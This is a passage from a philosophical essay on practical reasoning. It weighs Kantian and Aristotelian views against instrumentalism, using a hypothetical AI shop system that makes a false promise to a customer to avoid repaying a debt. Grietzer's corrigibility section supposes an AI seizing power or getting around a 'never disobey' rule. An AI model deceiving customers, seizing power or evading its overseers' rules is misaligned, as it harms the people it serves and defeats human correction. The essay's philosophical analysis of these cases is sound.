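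The Kantian argument relies heavily on the requirement that error be possible. Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, separates true irrationality from mere mistakes, such as taking vinegar for vodka. An irrational person violates a principle that she herself accepts. Some philosophers think that principles of reason only describe how beliefs about means affect people. On that view, "you really ought to see a dentist about that tooth" would mean only that you would go if you understood what the visit would do for you. If you understood and still stayed at home, the prediction would be false, but you would not have violated a principle.

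A person can will an end without wanting it. Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, considers someone with a duty to keep herself healthy, who has a reason to exercise even if she has no desire for health. Someone else may long to be healthy without ever making it her aim, and her longing alone gives her no reason to exercise. A desire can prompt a person to consider an action, but on this account only her decision to pursue an end gives her a reason to take the means to it.

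The weakest step is the claim that a commitment needs a reason for the end. Korsgaard argues that the mere fact that someone is going to pursue an end cannot make it true that she ought to do anything. The "ought" needs another source, which a reason for the end could provide. But "a reason for the end" could mean a consideration that the person takes to favour it, or one that really does favour it. The marathon runner could keep herself going with a bad reason, such as a false belief that running will cure her asthma. The steps above make it plausible that she must take something to favour her end, but they do not show that the end must be good, still less that reason requires everyone to pursue any particular end.

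Korsgaard also denies that the instrumental principle requires anyone to maximise the satisfaction of their desires. If a man wants both an affair and his marriage, the principle does not require him to prefer whichever would satisfy more of his desires overall. She thinks someone who tells him to seek the greatest total satisfaction has proposed an end and needs to defend it. A decision theorist could reply that a utility function only records what the man prefers. Korsgaard answers that "prefers" is ambiguous. He may well prefer the affair if the word refers to the strength of his desires, but if it refers to what he ought to choose, the theorist has assumed the conclusion.

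### What makes an action the agent's own

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard asks what makes an action something a person does, rather than something that a force inside her brings about. She gives the example of Jeremy, a student who sits down to study for an exam. He is restless, so he goes for a walk. A title in a bookshop window draws him inside, but before he finds the book, a friend invites him for a beer. The noise of the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without a drink and is in too much pain to study.

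Jeremy took a sensible means to each thing he wanted while he wanted it, but he hardly walked, bought no book, drank no beer and did not study. He acted on whichever impulse he had at the moment, so he could have accomplished anything only by luck. For Korsgaard, an action is a person's own when it comes from her as a whole, and she becomes a whole by governing her impulses with principles that apply beyond the present moment. Constituting herself in this way is part of acting, so she doesn't have to finish it before she can act.

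Korsgaard connects this idea to Kant's two imperatives. She argues that an action must conform to both because it is the agent's own way of causing something. Conforming to the hypothetical imperative makes the agent effective, and conforming to the categorical imperative, by acting on a self-chosen principle, makes the effects the agent's own. Philosophers call this position Kantian constitutivism because it derives the standards for action from what action is.

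Kant himself did not go this far. Korsgaard reports that he thought a highly rational being could calculate how to get the greatest sum of what it wanted without ever suspecting that there was a moral law. This description nearly fits the shop system. Korsgaard thinks Kant was wrong to allow for such a being, because he assumed that desire could give hypothetical imperatives their authority.

According to *Kantians Desire* (Pendlebury 2025), some recent critics think Korsgaard's picture of a person stepping back from their desires makes the desires look like alien, brute impulses, though several of these critics doubt that she really means it. The complaint is fair if a desire for a walk already presents the walk as worth taking. But even if each of Jeremy's desires presented its object as worthwhile, he would still need some way to decide between the beer and the examination.

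### Every deterministic policy is optimal for some reward

Reinforcement learning makes it possible to state exactly the claim that an agent cannot fail if its end is whatever it pursues. Take any deterministic policy π, a rule that gives exactly one action, π(s), in each situation s. Now define a reward that depends on the situation and on the action a:

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and R(s, a) = 0 otherwise

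An agent that follows π earns 1 at every step. With a discount rate γ below 1, its score is

J(π) = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

π earns 1 at every step, the most any policy can earn, so it is optimal for this reward. If γ is 0.9, for example, π scores 10. A policy that differs from π only at the third step loses 0.81 and scores 9.19. The proof also covers agents whose behaviour depends on their past, because s can include everything that has happened so far.

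So a delivery robot that circles a lamp post until its battery is flat is perfectly maximising something. The same is true of the trader with circular preferences, if we score him by how closely he follows his own habits. An observer can say that the robot is bad at delivering parcels, but can't prove from its behaviour alone that it chose bad means to its own end.

In practice, some rewards explain behaviour much better than others. Suppose a robot reaches the same front door from a dozen starting points, then drives into a pond on its thirteenth trip. "It was trying to reach the door" is a better explanation than "it was trying to do exactly what it did", because it is simpler and predicts what the robot will do from a fourteenth starting point. But an observer who prefers this explanation is relying on the merits of simple explanations as well as on the robot's movements. The observer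 may have good grounds to attribute a goal to the robot, but whether that goal gives the robot a standard of its own is a further question.

### Standards a system holds itself to

An engineer could reply that we can look for the goal in how people trained the system or in what it represents internally, instead of inferring it from behaviour. Either could provide a standard that the system's behaviour might fail to meet.

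The training objective is the less promising of these. Natural selection favoured humans who left descendants, but a nun who has no children has not chosen poor means to her own end. Selection explains why she has some of her desires, but she may not care about leaving descendants at all. Similarly, a training reward can explain why a system has some of its ends without being one of them.

A represented goal is harder to dismiss. If the shop system calculates that the false promise is its best option, but a faulty memory chip makes it pay the customer, it has done something it ranked lower. It has failed by a standard inside the system, and the reward constructed in the proof does not change that.

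The Kantian will answer that a system can contain a standard without holding itself to it. A washing machine may store a programme that ends with a spin, and if it stops before the spin, it has broken down, but nobody would call it irrational. Korsgaard (2009), in *The Activity of Reason*, says that a rational person follows a requirement, taking it as an instruction, rather than just having attitudes that happen to conform to it. A cook who accidentally knocks the salt cellar into the pan makes the same soup as one who adds salt because the recipe calls for it, but only the second is following the recipe.

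For this reason Korsgaard rejects the wide-scope reading of rational requirements, which says that these requirements only forbid certain combinations of attitudes. She imagines a chef who writes recipes in this style. An ordinary recipe says to add salt after frying the tomatoes and mushrooms. This chef worries that the cook may have added olives by mistake, so he writes only that she should either add salt or have already added olives by mistake. The cook does not know what to do next. A defender of the wide-scope reading can reply that coherence was never meant to tell her the next step, and that her reasons for making the dish have to do that. This is a good reply, but an instrumentalist who uses it has to explain where those reasons come from.

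To hold itself to a standard, a machine would plausibly have to at least notice when it has departed from the standard, treat the departure as an error, and correct it for that reason. Some agents built on language models do something similar when they test a program they have written, find that a test fails, and rewrite the code. A Kantian could reply that such an agent is still only conforming to the standard, since its checking is itself a trained process. But she would then have to explain how human self-correction is different, and she could not do so by saying that it has no cause.

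Korsgaard's argument implies that being programmed is not enough to disqualify something as an agent. She imagines a person who knows that a device in her brain determines everything she thinks today. If she decides to work, the device made her decide it, and if she rebels and goes shopping, the device made her do that too. Trying to outguess the device cannot help her choose, so she has to ignore it and decide as if she were free. Korsgaard also accepts that people cannot establish by introspection that they are rationally active, because something else might cause their thoughts to follow a rational sequence.

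This makes her view fairer to machines but harder to apply. If people cannot observe rational activity even in themselves, a transcript of a model checking its work will not prove that the model has or lacks it. We can reach a clear verdict on her view only when we know that a design leaves out something reasoning needs.

### Doubts about the requirement to take the means

Some philosophers accept that it must be possible to violate a norm and use this against Korsgaard. Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, argues that there is no instrumental norm of reason. He thinks people would have to be able to violate such a norm, and it would have to be reasonable to expect them to comply.

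In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay concludes that no version of the instrumental norm is both possible to violate and reasonable in what it demands. People could violate a norm that told them to take the means to whatever they desire, but it would require a man who wants to give his wife a sapphire ring, and can get one only by stealing, to steal it. If the norm let people give up the desire instead, someone who values world peace, and believes that the only way to achieve it is to kill half the world's population, would have to stop valuing peace. Both demands are absurd. The natural remedy is to apply the norm only to ends that people will. But the more closely willing an end resembles being set on it, the harder it is to see how anyone could will an end and not even try to take the means she believes necessary. Finlay instead traces each requirement to take means back to a particular desire.

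Korsgaard needs a case in which someone still wills an end but fails to take a step she knows is necessary. A man has resolved to have a painful tooth pulled on Friday. That morning he stands outside the dentist's office, knows this is his only chance, and cannot make himself go in. He has not decided to keep the tooth, and he walks home ashamed. Finlay could say that the man's resolve lapsed for a few minutes and then returned. But the shame is easier to explain if his resolve lasted throughout and he failed to act on it. The case gives some support to the view that people can fail to act on commitments they still hold, though it does not refute Finlay.

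Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, raises a different doubt, arguing that people have reasons to do whatever helps to bring about something worthwhile, whether or not it is among their ends. In his example, Annabel cares only about her career and is indifferent to feeding her two-year-old child. She still has a reason to feed the child, and so a reason to buy food. Conversely, deciding to kill someone does not give a would-be murderer a reason to buy poison.

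Raz agrees with Korsgaard that reasons for taking means depend on reasons for the ends. He accepts that having an end affects what it is rational for a person to do, but denies that this amounts to a distinct kind of rationality. If he is right, instrumentalism is false, but Korsgaard's argument against it fails because there is no special instrumental authority to explain. She would object that Raz treats reasons as facts that people find around them. In her view, reasons come from people's own reflection when they carry it through correctly. The marathon runner's problem does not settle this dispute about where reasons come from.

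Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, goes further and doubts that much of what philosophers call instrumental reasoning is about means. Someone who intends to respect a housemate's privacy may conclude that she should knock before entering. In this situation, knocking is what respecting his privacy consists in, not a way to produce a separate result. Sylvan contrasts this with pursuing disarmament to bring about peace, which is a result to promote. On this view, in much good reasoning people work out what to do for the sake of something they value, and calculating results is a poor model for it.

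A Kantian can welcome this, since respect for persons is central to Kant's ethics. It also identifies something the shop system lacks. The system can count honesty as a result by assigning a penalty to each lie, but it would then tell one lie to prevent two others if that lowered the total penalty. A person who values honesty by being honest would not treat her own lie as just one more item in the total. Sylvan's argument gives less reason to think people can do without means-end reasoning when the end is a result separate from the action, such as dry clothes or a cured infection.

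### Commitment without the moral law

A critic can accept that willing an end is a commitment but deny that the commitment needs a good reason. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, agrees with Korsgaard that people have a capacity for choice that goes beyond belief and desire. But he thinks people can commit themselves to ends they do not endorse, as they do when they act against their own better judgement (akrasia).

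Wallace describes a teacher who skips the class she is due to give on the first warm day of term and goes to the beach. She believes she should be teaching, and may not accept that the pleasures of the beach are a reason to miss the class. She can still plan the outing well or badly. If she knows the last bus leaves at ten and is still looking for her sunglasses at ten, she is failing by the standard of her own plan, even though the plan is a bad one.

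According to Wallace, Korsgaard answers that people who act like this make an exception for the moment or the case. He thinks this answer faces a dilemma. If the teacher accepts a principle that allows the exception, she is not acting against her judgement. If she knowingly violates the principle she accepts, her choice did not consist in accepting a principle that favoured it. Wallace's argument is the stronger one. Choosing an end seems to be different from judging it worthwhile, even if the two usually go together.

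Sylvan places Wallace among those who think the requirement to catch the bus comes from the rules for coherent belief, not from the value of the outing. Someone who intends to go to the beach must at least believe that it is possible that she will. If she also believes that she can get there only if she intends to leave now, and knows that she has no such intention, her beliefs conflict. This account explains the failure without appealing to morality, but it makes the fault look like one of belief, when the teacher's problem seems to be that she is not doing what she set out to do.

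*The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* defends a similar conclusion on Kant's behalf. In its example, a person is determined to lose 20 pounds and finds that the only way is to give up chocolate. As long as she really is determined to lose the weight, she has to want to give up chocolate. Because she also feels a strong urge to eat it, she experiences this necessity as a demand, something she ought to do. The demand comes from her own will and would exist even if there were no moral norms. Her reason for the end may be what the essay calls a subjective reason, which means only that she prefers pursuing the end to not pursuing it.

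This is a good account of how a demand can arise from a decision, but the dieter can also make the demand disappear by abandoning the diet, and then she is in the same position as the marathon runner in the rain. The essay's answer is that long-term health may matter to her happiness, so it would be imprudent to give up. On this view, every sentient being who can reason already has happiness as an end, so people do not choose it. Korsgaard thinks Kant was confused on this point. She argues that if people merely want happiness, they are not thereby required to do anything, and if they will it, they are free not to, so nature has not settled the matter. The appeal to happiness would not work for the shop system in any case, since we have not supposed that it is sentient or has a happiness to protect.

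These replies weaken the argument from instrumental reasoning to morality, but Korsgaard has a separate argument that agents who commit themselves to ends must also recognise the moral law. She argues that an agent causes things by willing them, that causes operate according to laws, and that a free agent cannot take her law from something outside her will. The agent must therefore act on principles she can regard as laws in their own right. But this establishes morality only if the principles an agent would accept for herself are those she would accept for anyone in her circumstances, and Korsgaard acknowledges that Kant still had to prove this. Without that proof, the Kantian argument strongly supports the claim that practical reasoners commit themselves to ends, but gives much weaker support to the claim that they must recognise the moral law.

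Millgram (2022), in *Practical Nihilism*, challenges Korsgaard's argument by appeal to practical nihilism, the view that there is no such thing as rationally working out what to do. On Millgram's reading, Korsgaard argues that instrumentalism is an unstable position between nihilism and the acceptance of richer principles. Any argument that leads a nihilist to accept instrumentalism will also lead her to accept richer principles, and any doubt an instrumentalist raises about those principles applies equally to the instrumental principle. Korsgaard concludes that we should accept the richer principles. Millgram calls her argument incomplete, because we could instead reject the instrumental principle too and accept nihilism. Millgram admits to having once drawn Korsgaard's conclusion too quickly.

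*Practical Nihilism* tries to make nihilism a serious option by arguing that people are much worse at finding effective means than they suppose. For centuries doctors confidently gave treatments that did not work. More recently, many spine specialists kept injecting medical cement into fractured bones after two careful trials had found it no better than a placebo. These cases are evidence that people reason badly about means, but it is hard to describe them that way without assuming that people ought to have reasoned better. A doctor who ignores a trial has made a mistake only if she should have done something with the result.

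Korsgaard's example of the device in the brain suggests another reply. A person deciding how to spend the morning cannot treat herself as a passive thing, because nothing she could do would count as acting on that view. She has to regard some considerations as reasons. This is a good answer for someone who has to act, but it does not apply to how she views a machine. An engineer can regard the shop system purely as a mechanism and still decide whether to switch it off. So even if people cannot be nihilists about themselves, they need some further ground for treating an AI system as a practical reasoner.

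### The Kantian verdict on the shop system

On Korsgaard's view, the verdict on the shop system depends on whether it has committed itself to profit. As we described it, it has not, because it can neither ask whether profit is worth pursuing nor hold itself to that end when tempted to stop. It therefore selects effective means without willing an end. A Kantian would say that it does not reason practically, so its false promise is neither rational nor irrational. The owner, who can ask whether profit is worth pursuing, is responsible for having set the system to work.

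If a more sophisticated system could step back from profit, ask whether to keep seeking it, and commit itself to the answer, it would be an agent in Korsgaard's sense, and she would hold it to the same standard as a human shopkeeper. Its principle would be something like "I will make a promise I do not intend to keep whenever this saves the shop money." If every business acted on this principle, customers would stop believing such promises, and making them would no longer save money. The system would be relying on other people to keep up the practice of honest promising while exempting itself. On the Kantian view, that is a defect in its reasoning, even if its estimates are accurate.

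## The Aristotelian view that practical wisdom shapes the ends

Kant tests a false promise by considering what would happen if everyone acted on its principle. On an Aristotelian view, a decent shopkeeper sees that the money belongs to the customer and gives it back, without having to imagine what would happen if every shop lied. Aristotle thought that seeing this is part of reasoning well about what to do, and that people can do it reliably only if they have good characters.

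### Cleverness and practical wisdom

In Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness, which he defines as skill in reaching any aim, good or bad. A wise person needs cleverness too, or she would see what was worth doing and fail to achieve it. A swindler can be just as clever, and Aristotle admits that he deliberates correctly in the sense that his calculations get him what he wanted. In the full sense he deliberates badly, because what he gets for himself is a great evil. Someone who does the right thing because of a false belief has not deliberated well either.

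Character matters because it shapes where practical reasoning starts. Suppose a host thinks her guests should feel welcome, notices a man standing alone, and goes over to talk to him. She did not arrive at her aim by calculation, since calculation needs an aim before it can begin. Aristotle holds that only a good person sees such starting points clearly, and that vice distorts them. A vain host in the same room sees a chance to talk to a famous guest while people are watching. He may reason correctly from there, even though his starting point is wrong.

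Aristotle concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good, or fully good without being practically wise. A child may be bold by nature, but if she cannot judge danger, her boldness will hurt her, just as a strong man who cannot see will fall badly. Since each quality requires the other, it is not obvious how anyone acquires either. Aristotle's answer is that they grow together. Parents teach a child to share before she understands why, and she comes to see the point of sharing as she gets used to it.

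An instrumentalist can say that the vain host simply wants something different, and that Aristotle calls this a failure to see only because he assumes there is a better end to see. The objection is fair. In this argument, Aristotle explains how a bad character could damage someone's reasoning if some ends are better than others, but he does not establish that they are.

Practical wisdom also requires knowledge of particular things. Someone who knows that light meat is easy to digest, but not which meats are light, will be less help to a sick person than someone who just knows that chicken is good for sick people. Aristotle thinks this knowledge takes years of experience, which is why a young person can be excellent at geometry but not practically wise.

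### Working out what an end asks for

Aristotle sometimes seems to agree with the instrumentalist. In W. D. Ross's translation, he says that virtue gives people the right aim, while practical wisdom "makes us take the right means". If practical wisdom did only this, it would be cleverness applied to good aims, and an engineer could supply the aims and leave the machine to find the means.

But "means" is narrower than the Greek. In another translation, *The Intellectual Virtues*, practical wisdom makes us do what leads to the target. David Wiggins argued in "Deliberation and Practical Reason" (1975–76) that Aristotle's phrase covers both what causes an end and what is part of it. A cloak causes warmth, whereas visiting a sick friend is part of being a good friend.

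Suppose a man gives a friend the manuscript of his novel and tells her he is about to leave his job to write full time. The novel is bad. If she only wanted to keep him cheerful until the weekend, she could ask which remark was most likely to do it, which is a question of cause and effect. But she wants to be a good friend, and she does not yet know what that requires. It might mean telling him before he resigns, or letting him make his own mistakes. Predicting his mood and his career will help her, but it will not settle which of these a good friend would do. When she decides that a good friend would tell him tonight, she makes her end more definite, and she can look for the right words only after she has done that.

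The title of Kolnai's *Deliberation is of Ends* (1962) reverses Aristotle's remark, and Sylvan counts Kolnai among those who think that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. One reason to think so is that once an end is completely fixed, the remaining question is what would bring it about, which someone with no interest in the end could answer just as well. The view is probably too strong, since a traveller working out how to reach the station in time is also reasoning about what to do.

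A person who specifies an end needs a way to avoid doing so arbitrarily. Henry Richardson raised this problem in his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, which draws on Aristotle's account of practical wisdom to solve it. In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*, Richardson (1994) later argued that people can determine even their final ends rationally. His main idea is that a good specification makes a person's ends fit together and support one another. If the woman also cares about honesty, and about the man's children, who depend on his salary, then telling him tonight fits her other ends better than praising the book does.

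An instrumentalist can accept much of this. Williams allowed that deliberation includes working out what would count as an entertaining evening, and the woman could be working out what would satisfy her desire to be a good friend. Instrumentalists and Aristotelians disagree about what would make her answer correct. For the instrumentalist, it is correct if it serves what she already cares about. An Aristotelian thinks she might also discover that what she had called friendship was mostly a wish to be liked, and that she had been wrong to settle for it. Richardson's standard does not guarantee such discoveries, because a thoroughly selfish person's ends can fit together very well.

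### Why rules run out

John McDowell's "Virtue and Reason" (1979) explains why the woman could not have looked the answer up. McDowell describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require. If rules could capture everything a kind person knows, someone with no feeling for kindness could get the right answers by applying the rules to the facts. He thinks no set of rules can do this, because however careful the rules are, there will be a case in which following them mechanically would be wrong. "Tell your friends the truth about their work" seems a good rule, but not when a friend is dying and the book is already at the printer's. We can add an exception for such cases, but eventually following the exception will also be wrong.

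McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to answer the objection that judgement without rules cannot be rational because nothing would make one verdict consistent with the next. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 996, 998, 1000, then 1004, and insists that he is going on in the same way. A second rule about how to apply the first will not help if he misunderstands that as well. Even in arithmetic, people rely at some point on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way. So if arithmetic is rational, kindness can be rational without a complete formula.

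McDowell's argument defends judgement against the charge of irrationality, but it does not prove that no rules could capture it. That claim rests on the experience of rules failing, and a longer list might still succeed. The argument also applies better to expert systems than to language models. The expert systems of early AI followed explicit rules meant to contain the knowledge of doctors or lawyers, which is the kind of codification McDowell rejects. According to *AI Ethics with Aristotle* (Ober and Tasioulas, 2024), this programme had failed by the late 1980s because it was too rigid for most human activities. Language models learn from examples, and nobody has written down what they learn as a list of rules, so McDowell's argument gives no reason to think that they could not make good judgements.

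### Acting within a practice

In *After Orthogonality*, a 2026 essay in The Gradient, Peli Grietzer argues that rational people do not have goals, by which he means final outcomes that all their actions serve, and that rational AIs should not have them either. He thinks people are rational when they align their actions with practices such as mathematics, friendship or art. He therefore considers it a mistake to respond to the worry about a machine with a bad goal by looking for a better one.

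Grietzer defines a practice as a network of actions, dispositions to act, standards for judging actions, and resources for acting. In the relevant kind of practice, actions that score well by its standards reliably, though not always, cause more such actions later. Someone who reasons within a practice wants it to go well in future, and tries to bring this about by acting well in it now. Grietzer summarizes this as "promote x x-ingly". A person who cares about kindness promotes kindness kindly, and a mathematician promotes mathematics by doing good mathematics.

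The essay's main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who says that mathematics can be good in many ways, such as having elegant proofs, clear exposition or strong theorems. He adds that the best work belongs to a larger story, because it builds on earlier achievements and leads to new ones. He finds it remarkable that work good in one way tends to produce work good in others, and tentatively suggests that a single notion of quality lies behind them all.

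Grietzer thinks it would be artificial to divide Tao's account, as a critic might, into a utility function over mathematical achievements and a theory about which achievements cause others. Ordinarily, the best mathematics a person can do is also roughly the best *mathematical* way for her to bring about more good mathematics, so she rarely has to decide whether she is doing it for its own sake or for its results. He admits that the two can differ. If a billionaire promised mathematics 100 billion dollars on condition that a leading mathematician did some long division by hand, the most useful piece of mathematics would not be the best. But he argues that unless the two usually coincided, the phrase "mathematical excellence" would not refer to anything.

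Grietzer also thinks the match should change how people reflect on their values. Suppose freedom reliably makes people healthier and more comfortable. Grietzer takes these effects as evidence that freedom is a real value and belongs to a healthy whole, whereas a philosopher who wants to reduce values to a few basic ones may conclude that freedom matters only as a means to health and comfort. Grietzer points out that people who defend quantum physics often mention its applications without meaning that only the applications matter.

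This is a believable description of how people argue, but it needs a limit. Two families in a vendetta might judge each act of revenge by its daring and cunning. A spectacular killing provokes another, and the young men who hear about it learn how to carry one out. The vendetta fits the definition of a practice as well as mathematics does. Grietzer says that his conditions for excellence are necessary but not sufficient, and he mentions forms of "anti-excellence" that also spread. So even when a practice sustains itself, an Aristotelian still needs an account of what is good to decide whether to take part in it.

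### Whether such an agent would be natural and safer

Grietzer also claims that this kind of agency could be natural for AI and that it would be safer than pursuing goals. He uses "natural" loosely for a group of related properties, such as being stable, being easy to learn, and tending to emerge from evolution or training.

His case for safety begins with scientists. If scientists cared only about spreading what they believed, they would have reasons to use fraud, bribery and propaganda whenever these worked better than honest papers. He argues that scientists can cooperate because they mostly limit themselves to promoting science scientifically. Their mistakes then have to survive the scrutiny of other scientists before they can do much damage.

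The same reasoning applies to corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. An AI that aimed to be as corrigible as possible over its lifetime might seize power to stop people from making it less corrigible. A simple rule such as "never disobey" may also fail, since an advanced system might find ways around it. An AI that promoted corrigibility corrigibly would try to stay open to correction in future, but only in ways that keep it open to correction now.

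Grietzer gives a first version of how such an agent could score its options. With small changes of notation, it is

S(a) = f(x(a)) + g(E(X | a))

Here x(a) measures how well action a meets the standard in question, such as honesty, and E(X | a) is the total honesty the agent can expect in its own later actions if it does a. The functions f and g turn these into points, and each has an upper limit, which is lower for g.

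Suppose f, the score for honesty now, runs from 0 to 10, and g, the score for honesty later, runs from 0 to 3. An editor could save her newspaper by faking one story, and would then print honest ones for twenty years. Faking it scores 1 on f and 3 on g, a total of 4. If she refuses, the paper will probably close, and she scores 10 and 0.5, a total of 10.5, so she refuses. Since g can never add more than 3 points, no amount of future honesty can make up for losing more than 3 points of honesty now. She might still make a smaller sacrifice, such as publishing a true story with slightly less explanation than she would like, if that lowered f from 10 to 9 but the time she saved raised g from 1 to 2.5, for a total of 11.5 instead of 11.

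The arithmetic does what Grietzer wants, and it avoids the problem of telling one lie to prevent two others. But using the formula requires a prior judgement of how honest each action is. Grietzer also relies on there nearly always being very kind or honest actions that also do a lot to promote kindness or honesty, which he asserts more than he argues for. A small piece of evidence for this is that GPT-5.6 Sol won in the vending simulation despite paying refunds, though refunds are only part of honest business.

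Grietzer presents other steps as conjecture. He suggests that these agents would resist a problem that goal-directed agents face, in which a part of the system that once served its goal gradually takes over, as a secret police force set up to protect democracy might take over the government. He thinks they would resist it because the same standard would apply to every part of the system. He also sketches conditions under which reinforcement learning might produce such agents, but reports no experiment in which it has.

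He is cautious about an AI mathematician. Opening a programming tool seems to be part of doing mathematics, and taking over the Earth for its computing power does not, but he finds the boundary hard to draw. A good boundary would not be enough either, because an AI therapist could treat a couple on Mars with great sensitivity and still strip the Earth of resources to become a better therapist for them. His solution is to treat care, kindness, respect and honesty as practices that govern how an agent does everything else, so the scheme's safety depends on these virtues, as Aristotle would expect.

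### Choices that a single number cannot rank

A virtuous person may still have to choose between two options when neither is better and they are not equally good. In the workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values*, Chang (2025) argues that AI designers do not allow for such choices because they assume that one option must be better than, worse than, or exactly as good as another.

Suppose a student is choosing between a career in philosophy (A) and one in computer science (B). She thinks carefully and finds neither better. Now improve the first slightly by adding 100 dollars a year to the salary, and call the result A⁺. If A and B were equally good, A⁺ would have to be better than B. In terms of a utility function U:

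If U(A) = U(B) and U(A⁺) > U(A), then U(A⁺) > U(B).

But the extra 100 dollars does not decide her choice, so A and B were not equal. They still seem comparable, since she can reason about them and would easily reject a much worse career. Chang says that A and B are on a par. A single utility function cannot represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

Chang argues that the student's difficulty need not come from ignorance about which career is better, because people face the same difficulty when they know everything relevant. For example, someone tasting two teas can find neither tastier, even though she is the authority on how they taste to her, and a small improvement in one need not make it tastier than the other. The example supports Chang's argument but is not conclusive, because people may be unable to detect very small differences in their own enjoyment.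 Chang also denies that such cases are merely vague. If they were, it would be acceptable to settle them by flipping a coin, and nobody should choose a foster home for a child that way.

When options are on a par, Chang thinks a person can commit herself to one of them, which gives her a new reason to choose it. She can also drift into one, choosing it without committing herself to it. Chang proposes that machines should report hard choices to people. For example, a hiring program might find that Arun is more productive, that Bing is more creative and a better colleague, and that they are on a par overall. The hiring committee could then commit itself to productivity, and the program would give productivity more weight in later cases. Predicting the commitment, even with perfect accuracy, would not be enough, because on Chang's view the new reason exists only if the committee actually commits.

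Ober and Tasioulas also deny that all values can be measured on a single scale. They think there are often several acceptable ways to balance values, and that people form their characters partly by choosing among them. This adds choice to the picture of wisdom as perception, because a wise person may see everything relevant and still have to decide.

A decision theorist could accept Chang's examples and keep using numbers. She could represent the student's values with several utility functions, and call one option better than another only if it scores higher on all of them. A⁺ would score higher than A on every function, but higher than B on only some. So Chang's argument counts against using a single numerical objective, but not against every use of numbers, and a mathematical model that Chang's collaborators are developing uses numbers for approximate differences in value. However, the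 student might exchange A⁺ for B and later exchange B for A, ending up with something worse than she started with. Committing to B would protect her, because she would then have more reason to keep B than to go back to A.

### Whether a utility function could do the same

Defenders of utility functions can reply to Grietzer and Chang that every deterministic policy is optimal for some reward, including a wise person's. If we describe outcomes in enough detail to include how she brought them about, we can assign low utility to those in which she lied, and the higher utility to whichever career the student commits herself to.

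Grietzer accepts this. He says that his agents may still count as maximising expected utility, but that the function would look unnatural, and his own formula for scoring actions is an unusual utility function. He opposes agents for whom means and outcomes are separate. One can identify such an agent by comparing two complete histories of the world that differ only in whether it performed a certain action. If its utility function gives them nearly the same value, the action mattered to it almost entirely for its effects.

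The main Aristotelian reply is that a function fitted afterwards records the result of deliberation but plays no part in it. The woman with the bad novel cannot use the function to decide what to say, because nobody can fill in the numbers until she has worked out what a good friend would do.

This is a good reply to someone who fits the function to choices already made, but it works less well if the function comes first. Suppose engineers trained a network on the verdicts of wise people, and it gave sensible scores to options nobody had considered. A system that acted on those scores would be using the function to choose. An Aristotelian should then say that the wisdom, if there is any, lies in the scoring, since picking the highest number is easy. The mathematics doesn't settle whether the network sees what matters or only imitates people who do.

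### Whether a machine could have practical wisdom

Aristotelians disagree about this. Ober and Tasioulas, writing about the models of 2024, argue that AI systems pursue the goals they are given, cannot ask whether ethical reasons support those goals, and can at best simulate virtue. They quote an example from Nigel Shadbolt and Roger Hampson in which a soldier who defuses a bomb has courage, but a robot that does the same job does not, because it feels no pain and does not fear death. The example is persuasive about courage, which is partly a way of handling fear. It is less clear that seeing why a customer deserves a refund requires similar feelings. Ober and Tasioulas do not rule out that later systems could reason practically.

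*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) bases the difference on what AI systems are. An acorn grows into an oak because of its own nature, but a bed is for sleeping on only because people make and use it for that. Fourie classes AI systems with the bed because their ends come from design, training and use. This fits the shop system, but the fact that an end comes from outside does not settle the question by itself. Children also get many of their first ends from other people, and Aristotle thought they came to have good ends of their own through good upbringing. Fourie must also claim that an AI system, unlike a child, has no nature of its own through which it could make those ends its own.

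In the abstracts of the University of Gdańsk's *Phronesis in Theory & Practice* (2025), Mario De Caro treats practical wisdom as a set of skills: moral perception, deliberation, motivation and the regulation of emotion. He suggests that AI could build on the first three, although it does not have emotions, and that learning from data suits an ethics that judges each case by its details. In another abstract, Christos Kyriacou takes the opposing view that it is harder for AI to learn morality as people do because people, unlike AI, respond to reasons autonomously, understand concepts, and have feelings and moral intuitions.

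Motivation is the hardest of De Caro's three skills to attribute to an AI system. A system could learn from examples to notice that a customer is upset and to work out what would be fair, but neither skill would make it care about being fair. For Aristotle, emotion is part of how people come to care and part of how they notice things. If he is right, De Caro cannot remove emotion from the list and expect the other skills to work as they do in people. But the behaviour of language models might show how much of moral perception is possible without emotion. Aristotle also reports that people call some animals practically wise because they show foresight about their own lives, so the everyday idea may allow for more than one kind of practical wisdom.

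### The Aristotelian verdict on the shop system

On Aristotle's view, the shop system is clever but lacks practical wisdom. It has deliberated well about how to make a profit, but that is not the same as deliberating well without qualification. Its deliberation never covers what running a good shop involves, so it cannot work out that paying debts is part of it.

The formula "promote x x-ingly" does not establish this verdict. Profit can pay for stock that brings in more profit, so a system could promote profit profitably while making false promises. The objection must be that profit is the wrong standard for a shopkeeper's work. Alasdair MacIntyre, from whom Grietzer takes the idea of a practice, distinguished the goods that belong to a practice, which people achieve only by doing it well, from external goods such as money. Fair dealing is part of keeping a shop well, so a shopkeeper who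 cheats customers has failed at her work even if she gets rich.

A good shopkeeper would also see the options differently from the system, which compares them only by expected profit. McDowell held that when a virtuous person sees what a situation requires, considerations on the other side are silenced, meaning that they no longer count as reasons at all. The shopkeeper knows that she could keep the money, but she does not see this as an advantage that honesty has to outweigh.

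If the owner added a large enough penalty for unpaid debts, the system would pay them. It would then be like the people Aristotle describes who do what is just, but not for its own sake. The customers would be better off, but the system would still lack practical wisdom. An Aristotelian would not call the original system wicked either, since wickedness is a corrupt view of what is good and the system has no view of what is good.

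Ober and Tasioulas find a disturbing precedent for such a system in Aristotle's *Politics*. Aristotle defended slavery by claiming that some people could carry out complicated plans but could not judge which ends were worth pursuing. The claim was false of the people who were enslaved, but it is a fair description of the shop system, so its owner may use it as a tool. Ober and Tasioulas add that if engineers ever built a machine with human powers of reason, it would be wrong to use it this way.

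## The view that practical reasoning is found in intentional action over time

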